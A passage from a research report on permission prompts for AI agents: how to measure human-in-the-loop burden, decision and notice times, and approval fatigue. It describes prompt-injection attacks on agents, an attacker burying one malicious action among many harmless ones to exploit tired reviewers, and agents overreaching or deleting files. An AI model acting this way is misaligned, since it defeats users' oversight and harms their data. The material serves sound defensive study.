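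AgentDojo's tasks are so short that there is little room to reduce the number of prompts. With o3-mini, even the always-ask agent needed only 0.8 interventions per completed task, so tasks like the ten-item list, for which endorsement helps most, must be rare in AgentDojo. In the Flowsh tests, the always-ask agent needed 6.7 to 9.7 prompts per completed task, which is probably closer to what users of coding agents would face.

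Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark of browser agents on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. The user asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and an attacker has planted instructions on the page. Prudentia's load was zero with all four models they tried, and no attack succeeded. The always-ask agent averaged 2.9 to 3.7 interventions on GitLab and 1.0 to 1.7 on Reddit.

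This result is weak evidence about Prudentia's planning. The agent never has to read untrusted text to post a comment or upvote, so hiding the text is enough, and Kolluri and colleagues report that FIDES performs similarly. The baseline is also weak, since it requires approval for every click and keystroke action, which few people would tolerate. Nor did a load of zero mean that the agent always succeeded, since Prudentia completed only half of the Reddit tasks with OpenAI's o1.

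### Prompts in runs that fail

HITL load leaves out failed runs. Kolluri and colleagues justify this by saying that a user would probably notice the lack of progress and stop the agent. In most of their failed runs, the agent kept attempting calls that the check rejected. But the user would have to spend time answering at least a few prompts before noticing the pattern. In the invented example, all three agents make the user answer five prompts about a bill that never gets paid, and none of the loads includes those prompts.

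Leaving out failures also makes an agent look better when it fails at difficult tasks. If the second agent in the example had failed to carry out the supplier's requests, its load would have fallen from 3 to 0. The load should therefore always appear next to TCR@∞. A separate count of prompts in failed runs would show how much work users do on tasks the agent doesn't complete.

TCR@0 has a different problem, because Kolluri and colleagues calculate it from runs in which the agent gets every approval it needs. A run with one approved call counts as a failure at k = 0, even though the agent might have found another way to complete the task if the user had refused. In the Flowsh results, 152 of the 267 Terminal-Bench runs (57%) succeeded without a prompt when an approver was available, while 165 (62%) succeeded when there was no approver. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is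 small enough to be partly chance.

### Whether the user answers correctly

Both measures assume that the user approves every acceptable call, and the security argument also assumes that the user refuses every malicious one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested both assumptions. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests and 91.7% of legitimate ones. A prompt that explained the action's consequences reduced approvals of unsafe requests to 24.2%, but also reduced approvals of legitimate ones to 85.8%.

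Wrongful refusals make TCR@k too optimistic, and more so at higher values of k. Suppose a user approves each legitimate request with probability 91.7%, independently of the others, and a single refusal ruins the task. The task then succeeds 92% of the time if it needs one approval, but 42% of the time if it needs ten. By this reasoning, reducing the number of prompts helps more than the measures show.

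Both agents offer less protection when users wrongly approve calls. An attacker's call that fails the check reaches the user with either agent, so if the user is equally careful, the always-ask agent is no safer. The user may well be more careful with fewer prompts. In 39 of 45 attacked runs with Flowsh, the first prompt the approver saw was the attack. However, Kim and colleagues used a simulated approver that never made mistakes, and they note that nobody has tested whether Flowsh's prompts help real users decide correctly.

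### One endorsement against ten approvals

Each intervention counts as one, whether the user glances at a meeting time or reads a four-page document. An average can also hide how unevenly prompts are distributed across tasks. In the Flowsh knowledge tasks, all the prompts came from tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data, which needed 2.5 prompts per completed task.

The equal weights matter most for endorsement, because one endorsement can expose the user to far more harm than one approval. Suppose an attacker adds an eleventh item to the to-do list that tells the agent to forward the user's contracts to an outside address. With separate approvals, the user sees a prompt that names the recipient and can refuse that call alone. If the user approves it by mistake, one bad action goes through.

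With endorsement, the user has to spot the extra item in the email before the agent has done anything. If the user misses it, the agent treats the attacker's instruction as trusted and can follow it without asking the user again. The agent can also send the contracts to someone who has no right to see them, because a trusted context is enough to allow a call to a tool that sends data out.

Measured by HITL load, this is an improvement from ten to one. That is probably fair for a short note from a colleague, because the user can read all of it and knows what it should contain, but ten approvals may be safer for a long web page. Kolluri and colleagues' main results combine endorsements and approvals. Reporting them separately would at least show how much of a reduction comes from asking broader questions.

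### Mistakes that no label can catch

A call can satisfy the policy and pass the check without being what the user wanted. If the user asks for a room on Friday and the model tries to book one on Thursday, the check allows the booking because all the data involved is trusted. An agent that always asks for confirmation would give the user a chance to notice the wrong day.

Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that information-flow checks can replace human approval for security but not in general, because the model may still invent facts or misread the request. Some organisations also require approval for legal or ethical reasons. Microsoft also warns developers that a model's mistake can cause an agent to do anything it can do for a user.

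This limits the argument for the always-ask baseline. Its first premise is that real agents ask for permission to guard against both attacks and mistakes, but the check replaces only the protection against attacks. So the two agents are equally secure against prompt injection but not equally safe overall. How much protection the user loses depends on how often people catch ordinary mistakes when reviewing permission prompts, which neither HITL load nor TCR@k measures.

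The check also does not cover harm that happens outside the agent's tools. In the password task, the agent showed the user a reset link from an untrusted email. The search had also returned an email from an AOL address with a similar-looking name. If the agent had shown a malicious link from that email, the run would still have needed no interventions, and the user might have typed the password into an attacker's website.

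## The time and effort one permission prompt takes

HITL load counts a prompt as one intervention whether the user answers it in three seconds or leaves the agent idle for an hour. To estimate the burden, researchers need to know how much of the user's time each prompt takes and how long the agent waits for an answer.

### Five quantities and how to log them

| Quantity | What it covers | How to log it |
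|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts, n | Every time the agent stops to ask | Count the prompts shown, including those in failed runs |
| Notice time, w | From the prompt appearing to the user looking at it | Record when the prompt appears and when its window comes to the front |
| Decision time, d | From the user looking at the prompt to the answer | Record when the window comes to the front and when the user answers |
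| Resumption time, r | From the answer to the user being back at full speed on other work | Compare how long the other work takes with and without prompts |
| Rule-writing time, S | Setting permissions in advance and revising them later | Record the time spent on the settings screen |

For one session,

agent's idle time = Σ (wᵢ + dᵢ)

user's time = S + Σ (dᵢ + rᵢ)

where both sums run over the n prompts. Decision time is the only quantity that appears in both lines, so the same prompt can cost the agent an hour and the user five seconds, or the other way round. The first line assumes that the agent has nothing else to do while it waits.

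Some products already log part of this. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a documentation page for the coding agent Claude Code, the agent can record how long each permission decision took, whether the answer was yes or no, and where the decision came from. However, the log contains only the total duration, w + d, so a 20-minute entry could come from a user who deliberated carefully or one who was away.

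In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a log that could separate the two, recording whether the participant had the agent's browser tab in front or had switched away while the agent worked. The method isn't perfect, since one participant deliberately kept the tab open to watch the agent while using a phone.

Resumption time is harder to log because the interrupted work usually happens in other programs. Pu and colleagues didn't record what participants did in other tabs, to protect their privacy. An experiment can avoid this problem by giving all participants the same second task and measuring how much longer it takes when prompts interrupt it.

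Researchers have put much of their effort into reducing the time users spend writing rules. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that 12 are designed to spare users the work of specifying rules. Six accept rules in plain language, five predict them from the user's request or other context, and one predicts them from the user's past decisions. In the five commercial agents they examined, users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could not inspect or control.

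### A simulated day with 18 actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured three of these quantities in an online study of 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each participant supervised a scripted assistant through one simulated day of email and travel planning.

The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning that the assistant went beyond what the user had asked for. It tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, for example, and to read the user's private messages. Everyone saw the same descriptions, but Yan divided the participants among three permission designs:

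- With **per-action approval**, participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With **automated review**, a model had judged every action before the study. It allowed eight and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- With **standing rules**, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five of the 18 actions belonged to no category and ran automatically.

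| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total intervention time | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Time per prompt | 7.9 s | 12.0 s | 9.0 s |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Required actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% | at most 97.1% |

The times per prompt are calculated from Yan's totals. Participants with standing rules spent a total of 3,414.6 s on 381 prompts, or about 98 s per participant. They spent another 31 s on average choosing the four rules. Yan describes completion of required actions as high in all three groups. With standing rules, participants could complete at most 374 of the 385 required actions, because "never" rules blocked the other 11.

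The study found no reliable difference in total time. After adjustment, standing rules took 12.9 s less than per-action approval, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 46.3 s less to 20.6 s more. The 22 s gap between automated review and per-action approval could also be due to chance.

Assignment was only partly random, because 19 of the 35 people with standing rules joined in a later round of recruitment that put everyone in that group. These later recruits don't explain why standing rules blocked less overreach than per-action approval. The difference was 25.0 percentage points among the 94 first-round participants and 20.1 points in the full sample.

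The actions were also simulated, so nobody stood to lose money or privacy by clicking "allow". People may take longer over a real payment, or hurry because they have real work to do. The participants had nothing else to do during the session, which took about 11 minutes on average, so the study provides little information about notice time and none about resumption time.

The blocking rates only measure protection against an assistant that does too much, because Yan did not include prompt injection. Participants also welcomed some of the overreach. When the assistant asked to call the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of the people with per-action approval said yes.

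### Why 44% fewer prompts saved 16% of the time

Automated review cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, a reduction of 44%, but total time fell by only 16%, most likely because the model removed the easiest prompts. All eight removed prompts were for required actions, and most were routine, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations or correcting the time of a calendar event. The ten that remained included every overreach action, two deletions and a payment.

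If participants would have spent the same 120 s on those ten prompts with either design, the other eight took 22.1 s in total, or 2.8 s each, compared with 12 s for each of the ten harder ones.

Software practitioners describe a similar habit. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 76.6% said they check requests more carefully when the agent asks to write, to delete or to raise its own privileges.

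Another possible explanation is that participants with automated review slowed down because they took each prompt as a warning, knowing that the assistant would ask only about actions it was unsure of. Yan compared different groups of people and can't rule this out. But if those participants had used the extra seconds to be more careful, they would probably have refused more overreach, and they refused slightly less.

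A reduction in prompts therefore shouldn't be reported as a reduction in time. Flowsh, for example, may save users much less time than its large drop in prompts implies. The saving could also be larger than Yan's results suggest, because labels don't depend on how routine an action looks. A check may allow a large payment without a prompt because all its details came from the user, and people read that kind of request slowly.

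### When the standing rule is "ask"

Standing rules seldom saved time in Yan's study. They save time when one decision covers many later actions, but 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

If everyone had chosen "ask" throughout, each person would have seen 13 prompts, since five actions ran automatically whatever the rules were. People saw 10.9 on average, so their rules removed about two prompts per person. This saved each person about 19 s, but setting up the rules took 31 s, so they would save time overall only if they stayed in force for a second day like the first. Yan expects the savings to grow with use, which is reasonable if people leave their rules alone, but the study covered only one day.

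Participants preferred "ask" partly because the categories were broad. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride the user wanted and the lounge pass the user hadn't requested, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have been right every time. Before the study, Yan had shown participants two examples from each category. In 66 cases a participant gave different answers to the two examples, and 53 of these ended in an "ask" rule.

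The choices for private information are harder to explain this way. Of the 35 participants, 23 chose "ask", even though both actions in that category were overreach and "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task. The participants didn't know which actions were coming, so they may have thought it prudent to keep the decision open.

Standing rules didn't protect participants from overreach. Participants approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that their "ask" rules referred to them, or 66.8%, compared with 40.3% with per-action approval. The two rates cover different mixes of decisions, because people who had chosen "never" saw no prompts in that category. But even if every automatic block counts as a refusal and every automatic run as an approval, 60% of overreach went ahead with standing rules. In 56 cases, participants were prompted about an action they had said beforehand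 the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

A live version would probably produce more prompts than the study did. Yan fixed the category of every action in advance, but a real system has to work out what each tool does. In a separate test, a model sorted tools by their names and descriptions, and Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%.

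### Reusing an approval within limits

Yan suggests building narrower rules out of repeated approvals, for example by allowing messages to a recipient the user has already approved. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, tested a system of this kind, called ConLeash. It works as follows:

1. A model classifies the proposed tool call by where it reads from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is and what the call changes.
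2. A rule engine compares the result with the limits that the user has already approved. A call within those limits runs without a prompt.
3. For any other call, the user sees several options of different breadth, such as allowing searches in one file or in the whole folder. The choice becomes a new rule.

If the user allows searches in a sales folder, ConLeash doesn't prompt for later searches there, but it does prompt for a search of the user's whole home directory. Ordinary "always allow" buttons often approve the tool itself, so the same click would permit both. ConLeash also passes sensitivity labels from one call to the next, a form of taint tracking, and lets users state bans in plain language. No later approval can override these bans.

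Li and colleagues compared ConLeash with a conventional interface offering "allow", "deny" and "always allow". Sixteen people each worked through three recorded tasks with either interface, then three more with ConLeash and a live agent. ConLeash let 41.9% of tool calls through because they fell within limits the participant had already set. With ConLeash, participants chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% in the conventional interface, presumably because ConLeash's permission was narrower.

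The ratings below are medians on a five-point scale, where 5 means strong agreement.

| Statement | Conventional | ConLeash |
|---|---|---|
| I understood what I was authorising | 4 | 5 |
| The prompts were not overly disruptive | 3 | 4 |
| I could decide quickly | 3 | 4 |
| Later actions stayed within what I intended | 3 | 5 |

Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and all 16 said they would trust it over a model-based reviewer such as Claude Code's auto mode if the two disagreed. The sample is small, and they could easily tell which interface was the new one.

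The 41.9% figure also isn't a reduction compared with the conventional interface, where "always allow" removes later prompts too, and more of them per click because it is so broad. Li and colleagues logged the time of every decision, but their usability results don't include the number of seconds per prompt. Choosing between several scopes may take longer than choosing between yes and no, even though participants felt that they decided quickly.

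ConLeash prompts the user less often but slows the agent. In their abstract, Li and colleagues report an overhead of 8.2 ms per step, but this covers only the rule engine. The model that classifies each call takes another 4.69 s. Over 100 calls, classification would take 469 s and spare the user about 42 prompts, or 11 s of agent time for each prompt avoided. That is about as long as the 8 to 12 s that Yan's participants spent on a prompt, so someone who watches the agent work would save almost no time. Li and colleagues expect that classifying calls in advance and storing the results would remove most of this delay.

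### Predicting the user's answer

A system could also learn from past answers and stop asking. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 205 people about sharing personal data with an imagined assistant and the tools it uses. For each item, such as a passport number or a list of favourite films, participants could answer "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share".

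The researchers then built a predictor that combined a language model with a recommendation algorithm like those that suggest films. The language model used a description of the user and the user's earlier answers, and the algorithm used the choices of people with similar answers. The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, but it would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases in which the user had refused.

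This accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because always predicting "share" would have been right for 69.3% of the decisions in the data. The predictor's accuracy was only 66.9% with no past answers to learn from, and 77.7% with answers to between one and four earlier requests.

When the system acted only on predictions it was confident about, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided only 25.9% of the requests and left the rest to the user. Out of 100 requests, it would decide about 26 and get one or two of those wrong. The requests that are easiest to predict are probably also quick for people to answer, so the saving in decision time may be well below 26%.

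The test by Wu and colleagues also used only the "always" and "never" answers, which averaged 33.8% and 10.7% of responses across the survey. In more than half of the responses, people wanted the assistant to ask again, much as Yan's participants did when they set their rules. A predictor that answers for these users would save them time but override their stated preference to be asked.

Salerno and colleagues raise a further objection to any system that learns from clicks. Several practitioners they interviewed had approved requests because they were tired, in a hurry or used to the prompt. A system trained on such approvals would learn to repeat decisions that the user hadn't really considered.

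### What practitioners say about prompts

The interviews also show why the number of prompts matters even when each takes only seconds. One practitioner complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Another read every request before approving it and called this exhausting. A third said there were too many requests to go through.

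In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Many look at only part of the request, with 31.8% checking which file it names and 25.2% focusing on the command or title. The answers are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people became less careful over time than the 33.6% who admitted it.

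Average decision times hide these differences. A mean of 8 s could come from a group in which everyone reads for 8 s, or from one in which half the people click after 2 s and the rest read for 14 s. The first group would catch more attacks in the same total time. Researchers should publish the distribution of decision times and the share of answers that came too quickly for anyone to have read the prompt.

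In the same survey, 22.4% of respondents refuse to give blanket permission and prefer to decide each time. For them, a prompt is partly a benefit, because it gives them some control.

### Leaving the agent and coming back

Many users don't watch an agent while it works. Pu and colleagues asked 16 employees of a large technology company to make short videos or build small web tools with an agent, and told them to behave as they normally would while waiting. With the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 s, and participants left the agent's tab during 26 of the 56 waits. In earlier interviews, daily users of agents said watching felt like wasted time, but when they switched to other work, it absorbed them for longer than they intended. One reported missing the end of a run "all the time", even while trying to watch for it.

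Longer absences are common in coding. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of coding-agent sessions, found a median gap of 1.4 minutes before the user's next message, and one gap in ten lasted at least 20.6 minutes. These gaps come between requests rather than at permission prompts, and they include time users spend reading the agent's work and thinking about what to do next. Still, they suggest that a 20-minute wait is not unusual.

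Research on interruptions usually measures resumption lag, the delay before a person returning to a task takes the next useful step. Developers can need much longer to recover their full understanding of the task. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research that puts recovery from on-screen interruptions at 10 to 15 minutes for someone fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes for work on architecture or security. It also cites a study of 4,910 tasks by 17 developers, which found that self-interruptions can be more disruptive than external ones. Turning off notifications may therefore not help a user who keeps checking on the agent.

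These recovery times can't apply to every prompt. If each of the 18 prompts in Yan's per-action group had taken even ten minutes to recover from, the participants would have lost three hours. The figures make sense only for a prompt that interrupts demanding, unrelated work, and several prompts in quick succession probably require only one recovery. The burden also doesn't always appear as lost time. *Omo* (2026), which deals with returning to an agent's work, cites a 2008 paper by Mark, Gudith and Klocke with the subtitle "More speed and stress". People who hurry to catch up may finish on time but feel worse, which measuring time alone wouldn't show.

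The time and effort a prompt takes depend largely on what the user is doing when it appears. Suppose an agent has six minutes of work to do and stops once for a prompt that takes 12 s to answer. One user is watching and notices after 2 s. Another is in a meeting and returns 20 minutes after the prompt appears. A third is fixing a bug in another window, responds to a notification after one minute, and then needs ten minutes to recover from the interruption.

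| | Watching | Back after 20 minutes | Called back by a notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice time | 2 s | 20 min | 1 min |
| Decision time | 12 s | 12 s | 12 s |
| Agent's idle time | 14 s | 20 min 12 s | 1 min 12 s |
| Task finished after | 6 min 14 s | 26 min 12 s | 7 min 12 s |
| Resumption time | 0 | 0 | 10 min |
| Time spent watching | about 6 min | 0 | 0 |

All three runs have a HITL load of 1 and a decision time of 12 s. The user who went to the meeting spent the least time on the agent but waited longest for the result. The notification brought the result forward by 19 minutes but took ten minutes from other work, which is worthwhile only if someone is waiting for the result. The user who watched lost about six minutes, nearly all of them spent waiting for a prompt that took seconds to answer.

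An average over many prompts can hide the long waits. Participants in the Pu study spent 35% of their waiting time in other tabs. If a user is away for that same share of prompts and always returns after 20 minutes, the median notice time is close to zero, but the mean is seven minutes.

Waits also add up, because the agent usually can't reach the next prompt until the user has answered the last one. In Yan's study, automated review removed eight routine prompts that would have taken someone who was watching only about 22 s in total. If the user had been away for 20 minutes at each prompt, removing them would have saved the agent two hours and 40 minutes. The number of prompts is therefore a poor guide to the time an attentive user loses, but it predicts the delay much better when the user is away.

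The timing of prompts matters for the same reason. Ten approvals spread across a run could delay the agent by more than three hours if the user is away, while ten requested together before the user leaves would take about two minutes. An agent can request approvals early only if it can predict which calls it will make, as Prudentia's planner tries to do before it opens untrusted text.

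## Approval fatigue: what happens to protection as prompts accumulate

A permission prompt is worth the user's time only if the user refuses dangerous actions. Approval fatigue, in which people review prompts less carefully as they accumulate, makes such refusals less likely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how people get used to confirmation prompts and approve actions without scrutiny, so the prompts no longer act as a check. Information-flow checks reduce the number of prompts, but they still depend on the user's answer whenever a prompt appears.

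### Four reasons for clicking "allow"

Users may approve a request because they are tired, no longer notice the prompt (habituation), or don't understand it, or because the action is safe. Many authors also call habituation "approval fatigue", but the causes need different remedies. The table suggests how to distinguish them in a test.

| Reason | What happens | What a test would find | What might help |
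|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | The user could recognise the danger but makes less effort after many decisions | Users catch fewer dangerous requests late in a session, and more again after a break | Fewer prompts, breaks |
| Habituation | The user no longer notices a familiar prompt | Users catch more when the prompt looks different | Rarer or more varied prompts |
| Lack of understanding | The user reads the prompt but can't tell what the action would do | Users miss dangerous requests from the start, and catch more with an explanation | Clearer prompts |
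| Reasonable approval | The user correctly judges the action to be safe | Users approve safe requests and refuse dangerous ones | Nothing, or fewer prompts to save time |

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues separately measured users' attention to and understanding of the screens that Android phones showed in 2011 before installing an app. During an installation, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions, both in an online survey of 308 users and in a laboratory study of 25. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what certain permissions allow, so getting everyone to look at the screen would not have been enough.

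### What a 97% approval rate shows

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click by reflex.

The approval rate can't show this by itself. Suppose a share p of prompts concern dangerous actions, and the user refuses a share h of those and a share r of the safe ones. The approval rate is then

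A = (1 − p)(1 − r) + p(1 − h).

Suppose one prompt in 200 is dangerous. A careful user refuses every dangerous action, and also refuses 2.5% of the safe ones because the agent chose a clumsy approach. This user approves 97.0% of prompts. A careless user who refuses 2.5% of prompts at random approves 97.5%, a difference of only half a percentage point, but stops just one in 40 dangerous actions.

A high approval rate proves that users are careless only if dangerous requests are common. Users who approve 97% of prompts refuse 3%. If 10% of prompts were dangerous, they would be approving at least 70% of the dangerous actions. But if fewer than 3% are dangerous, which seems more likely for a coding agent, users could be refusing all of them. The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't prove carelessness either, because the agent may have become better at proposing sensible commands.

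Researchers who study browser warnings have the same problem interpreting click-through rates. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, point out that people who click through a warning may have ignored it or made an informed decision that it was a false alarm. The rates for malware and phishing warnings are easy to interpret because nearly all of these warnings are correct, so the ideal rate is close to zero. Certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't verify a site's identity, often result from a badly configured server, so clicking through may be sensible.

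Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't accept everything the agent proposes. The difference doesn't prove that they neglect permission prompts, because a plan can be unsuitable in many ways unrelated to danger, and rejecting one is a normal way to give the agent further instructions. To find out whether users catch dangerous requests, a researcher has to plant a request known to be dangerous.

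### Anthropic's experiment with a planted command

In an experiment it published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command shown in a permission prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study, which took place in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous, because only the text had changed.

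The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer, a model that judges tool calls in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The table gives the remaining combinations, derived from Anthropic's totals.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
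| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed (5%). Requiring approval from both the reviewer and the tester would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. This decline explains only a small part of the failures. If testers had kept refusing at the early rate, they would still have caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands overall, instead of 13.6%. The other misses must have different causes, such as habits from earlier work, commands the testers didn't understand, or the knowledge that nothing of their own was at risk.

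The artificial setting may have inflated the number of approvals by Anthropic's testers. Akhawe and Felt compared their field data on browser warnings with earlier laboratory studies. In the laboratory, 55% to 80% of participants clicked through a Firefox certificate warning, whereas real users clicked through a similar one 33% of the time. In one of the laboratory studies, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, either because they felt safe or because they wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers had the same reasons to approve prompts. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual.

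Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment compares different people early and late in their sessions rather than tracking how each person changed. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the command's position. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly the fastest clickers, some of the drop would be due to differences between testers rather than the number of prompts they had seen.

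The comparison with the automated reviewer also needs a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100% on this test. Anthropic was evaluating its own product and published the results in an announcement that made the automated reviewer the default. An outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which helps, but the announcement describes the planted commands only as clearly dangerous, so readers can't judge how hard they were to recognise.

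The 13.6% does not measure human vigilance in general. In Yan's simulated day, people who reviewed each action individually refused about 60% of the actions that overreached. They saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, and might have wanted to refuse more than a third of the actions. The testers, by contrast, saw shell commands, nearly all of them harmless.

### What the decline means for an information-flow check

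If the drop from 17% to 5% comes from the number of prompts, an information-flow check could more than triple the chance that the user stops an attack. With an agent that always asks, the attacker's command might reach the user after 50 other prompts, when the user has a 5% chance of refusing it. With the check, the command might be one of the first prompts the user sees, as it was in most of the attacked Flowsh runs. The chance of refusal would then be 17%, so about five in six attacks would still succeed.

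Asking for approval too often can make an agent less safe, even if it asks about more of the dangerous actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows this with a simulated user who tires. The user catches every dangerous action during the first C prompts. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each prompt until it reaches 20%. Turan applied the model to 125 coding actions, 83 of which needed approval or should have been blocked. With C = 25, the agent let 57% of the dangerous actions through when it asked about every action, and 42% when it asked about only the 64% of actions with the highest risk scores. When it asked about fewer than that, more dangerous actions ran without review.

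An attacker could exploit approval fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. If the agent asks about 88% of 50 harmless actions, the user sees 44 prompts before the malicious one. That is 19 more than the 25 the user can handle, so the chance of missing the attack rises to about 40%. If the agent asks about only 26% of the harmless actions, the user sees 13 prompts and still catches the attack.

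Turan acknowledges that these results follow from an assumed fatigue curve, not from observing people. Anthropic's data support the curve's downward slope but not its starting point, since Turan's user starts by catching everything, while the testers started at about 17%.

Assumptions about the user can decide how effective a prompt appears. In the simulations of *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), asking a simulated reviewer to check actions based on tainted data reduced successful attacks from 23.1% to 8.7%, with 0.57 prompts per benign task. If the reviewer had caught dangerous actions only as often as Anthropic's testers did, the same number of prompts would have reduced successful attacks to about 20% at best.

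### Experience and awareness of the risks

People may also become less careful over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked coding agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base). Reviewers approved 30.1% of the requests in the earlier part of their record and 36.8% in the later part. The average number of comments fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of the reviews. Over roughly the same months, approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

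Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, especially because reviewers commented less. But if the agents' code improved, even a perfectly careful reviewer would approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Without planted faults, a rising approval rate is as hard to interpret as Claude Code's 97% approval rate.

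Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to make people more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who knew of at least one security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. A large gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

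Developers who review code carefully weren't clearly more careful about permissions either. Of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve actions without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less closely when the agent did ask for approval. These self-reports from a single survey can't establish causes, but they suggest that warning users about the risks is unlikely to solve the problem.

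### Avoiding the prompts

Many people stop the prompts from appearing. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

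Many of these rules permit far more than they seem to. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive because it can run any code the agent writes. The wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who have written rules. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who has written a rule lets the agent run almost anything without a prompt. If they are percentages of rule writers, about a quarter of all users do.

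The 97% approval rate excludes commands run in sessions where prompts are bypassed. As a rough illustration, if a quarter of dangerous commands came up in those sessions and users refused 13.6% of the rest, prompts would stop only about 10% of all dangerous commands.

Bypassing prompts can still be reasonable. Salerno and colleagues found that 82.2% of the practitioners they surveyed were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. If the agent can reach only a disposable copy of the project, a prompt before each command adds little protection.

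In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built RTBAS, examined cases in which agents had no such limits or the limits failed. They collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that destroyed or leaked files or had flaws that could lead to this. Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the reports (36%). In 80 of these, the agent's actions went ahead with automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide sensibly. Six reports involved both.

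Even an alert user might have approved the 31 uninformative prompts, so they are not evidence of fatigue. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Automatic approval is more closely related to fatigue, because users who turn it on may otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. One person turned off a tool's delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

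These numbers don't measure how often bypassing prompts causes damage. People are more likely to post about a dramatic loss than a minor one, and nobody knows how many automatically approved sessions ended without trouble. A prompt would not necessarily have prevented the 80 automatically approved cases either. Most reports probably had several causes, since the model's mistakes contributed to 168 and weak safeguards in the surrounding software contributed to 218.

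### Browser warnings and phone permissions

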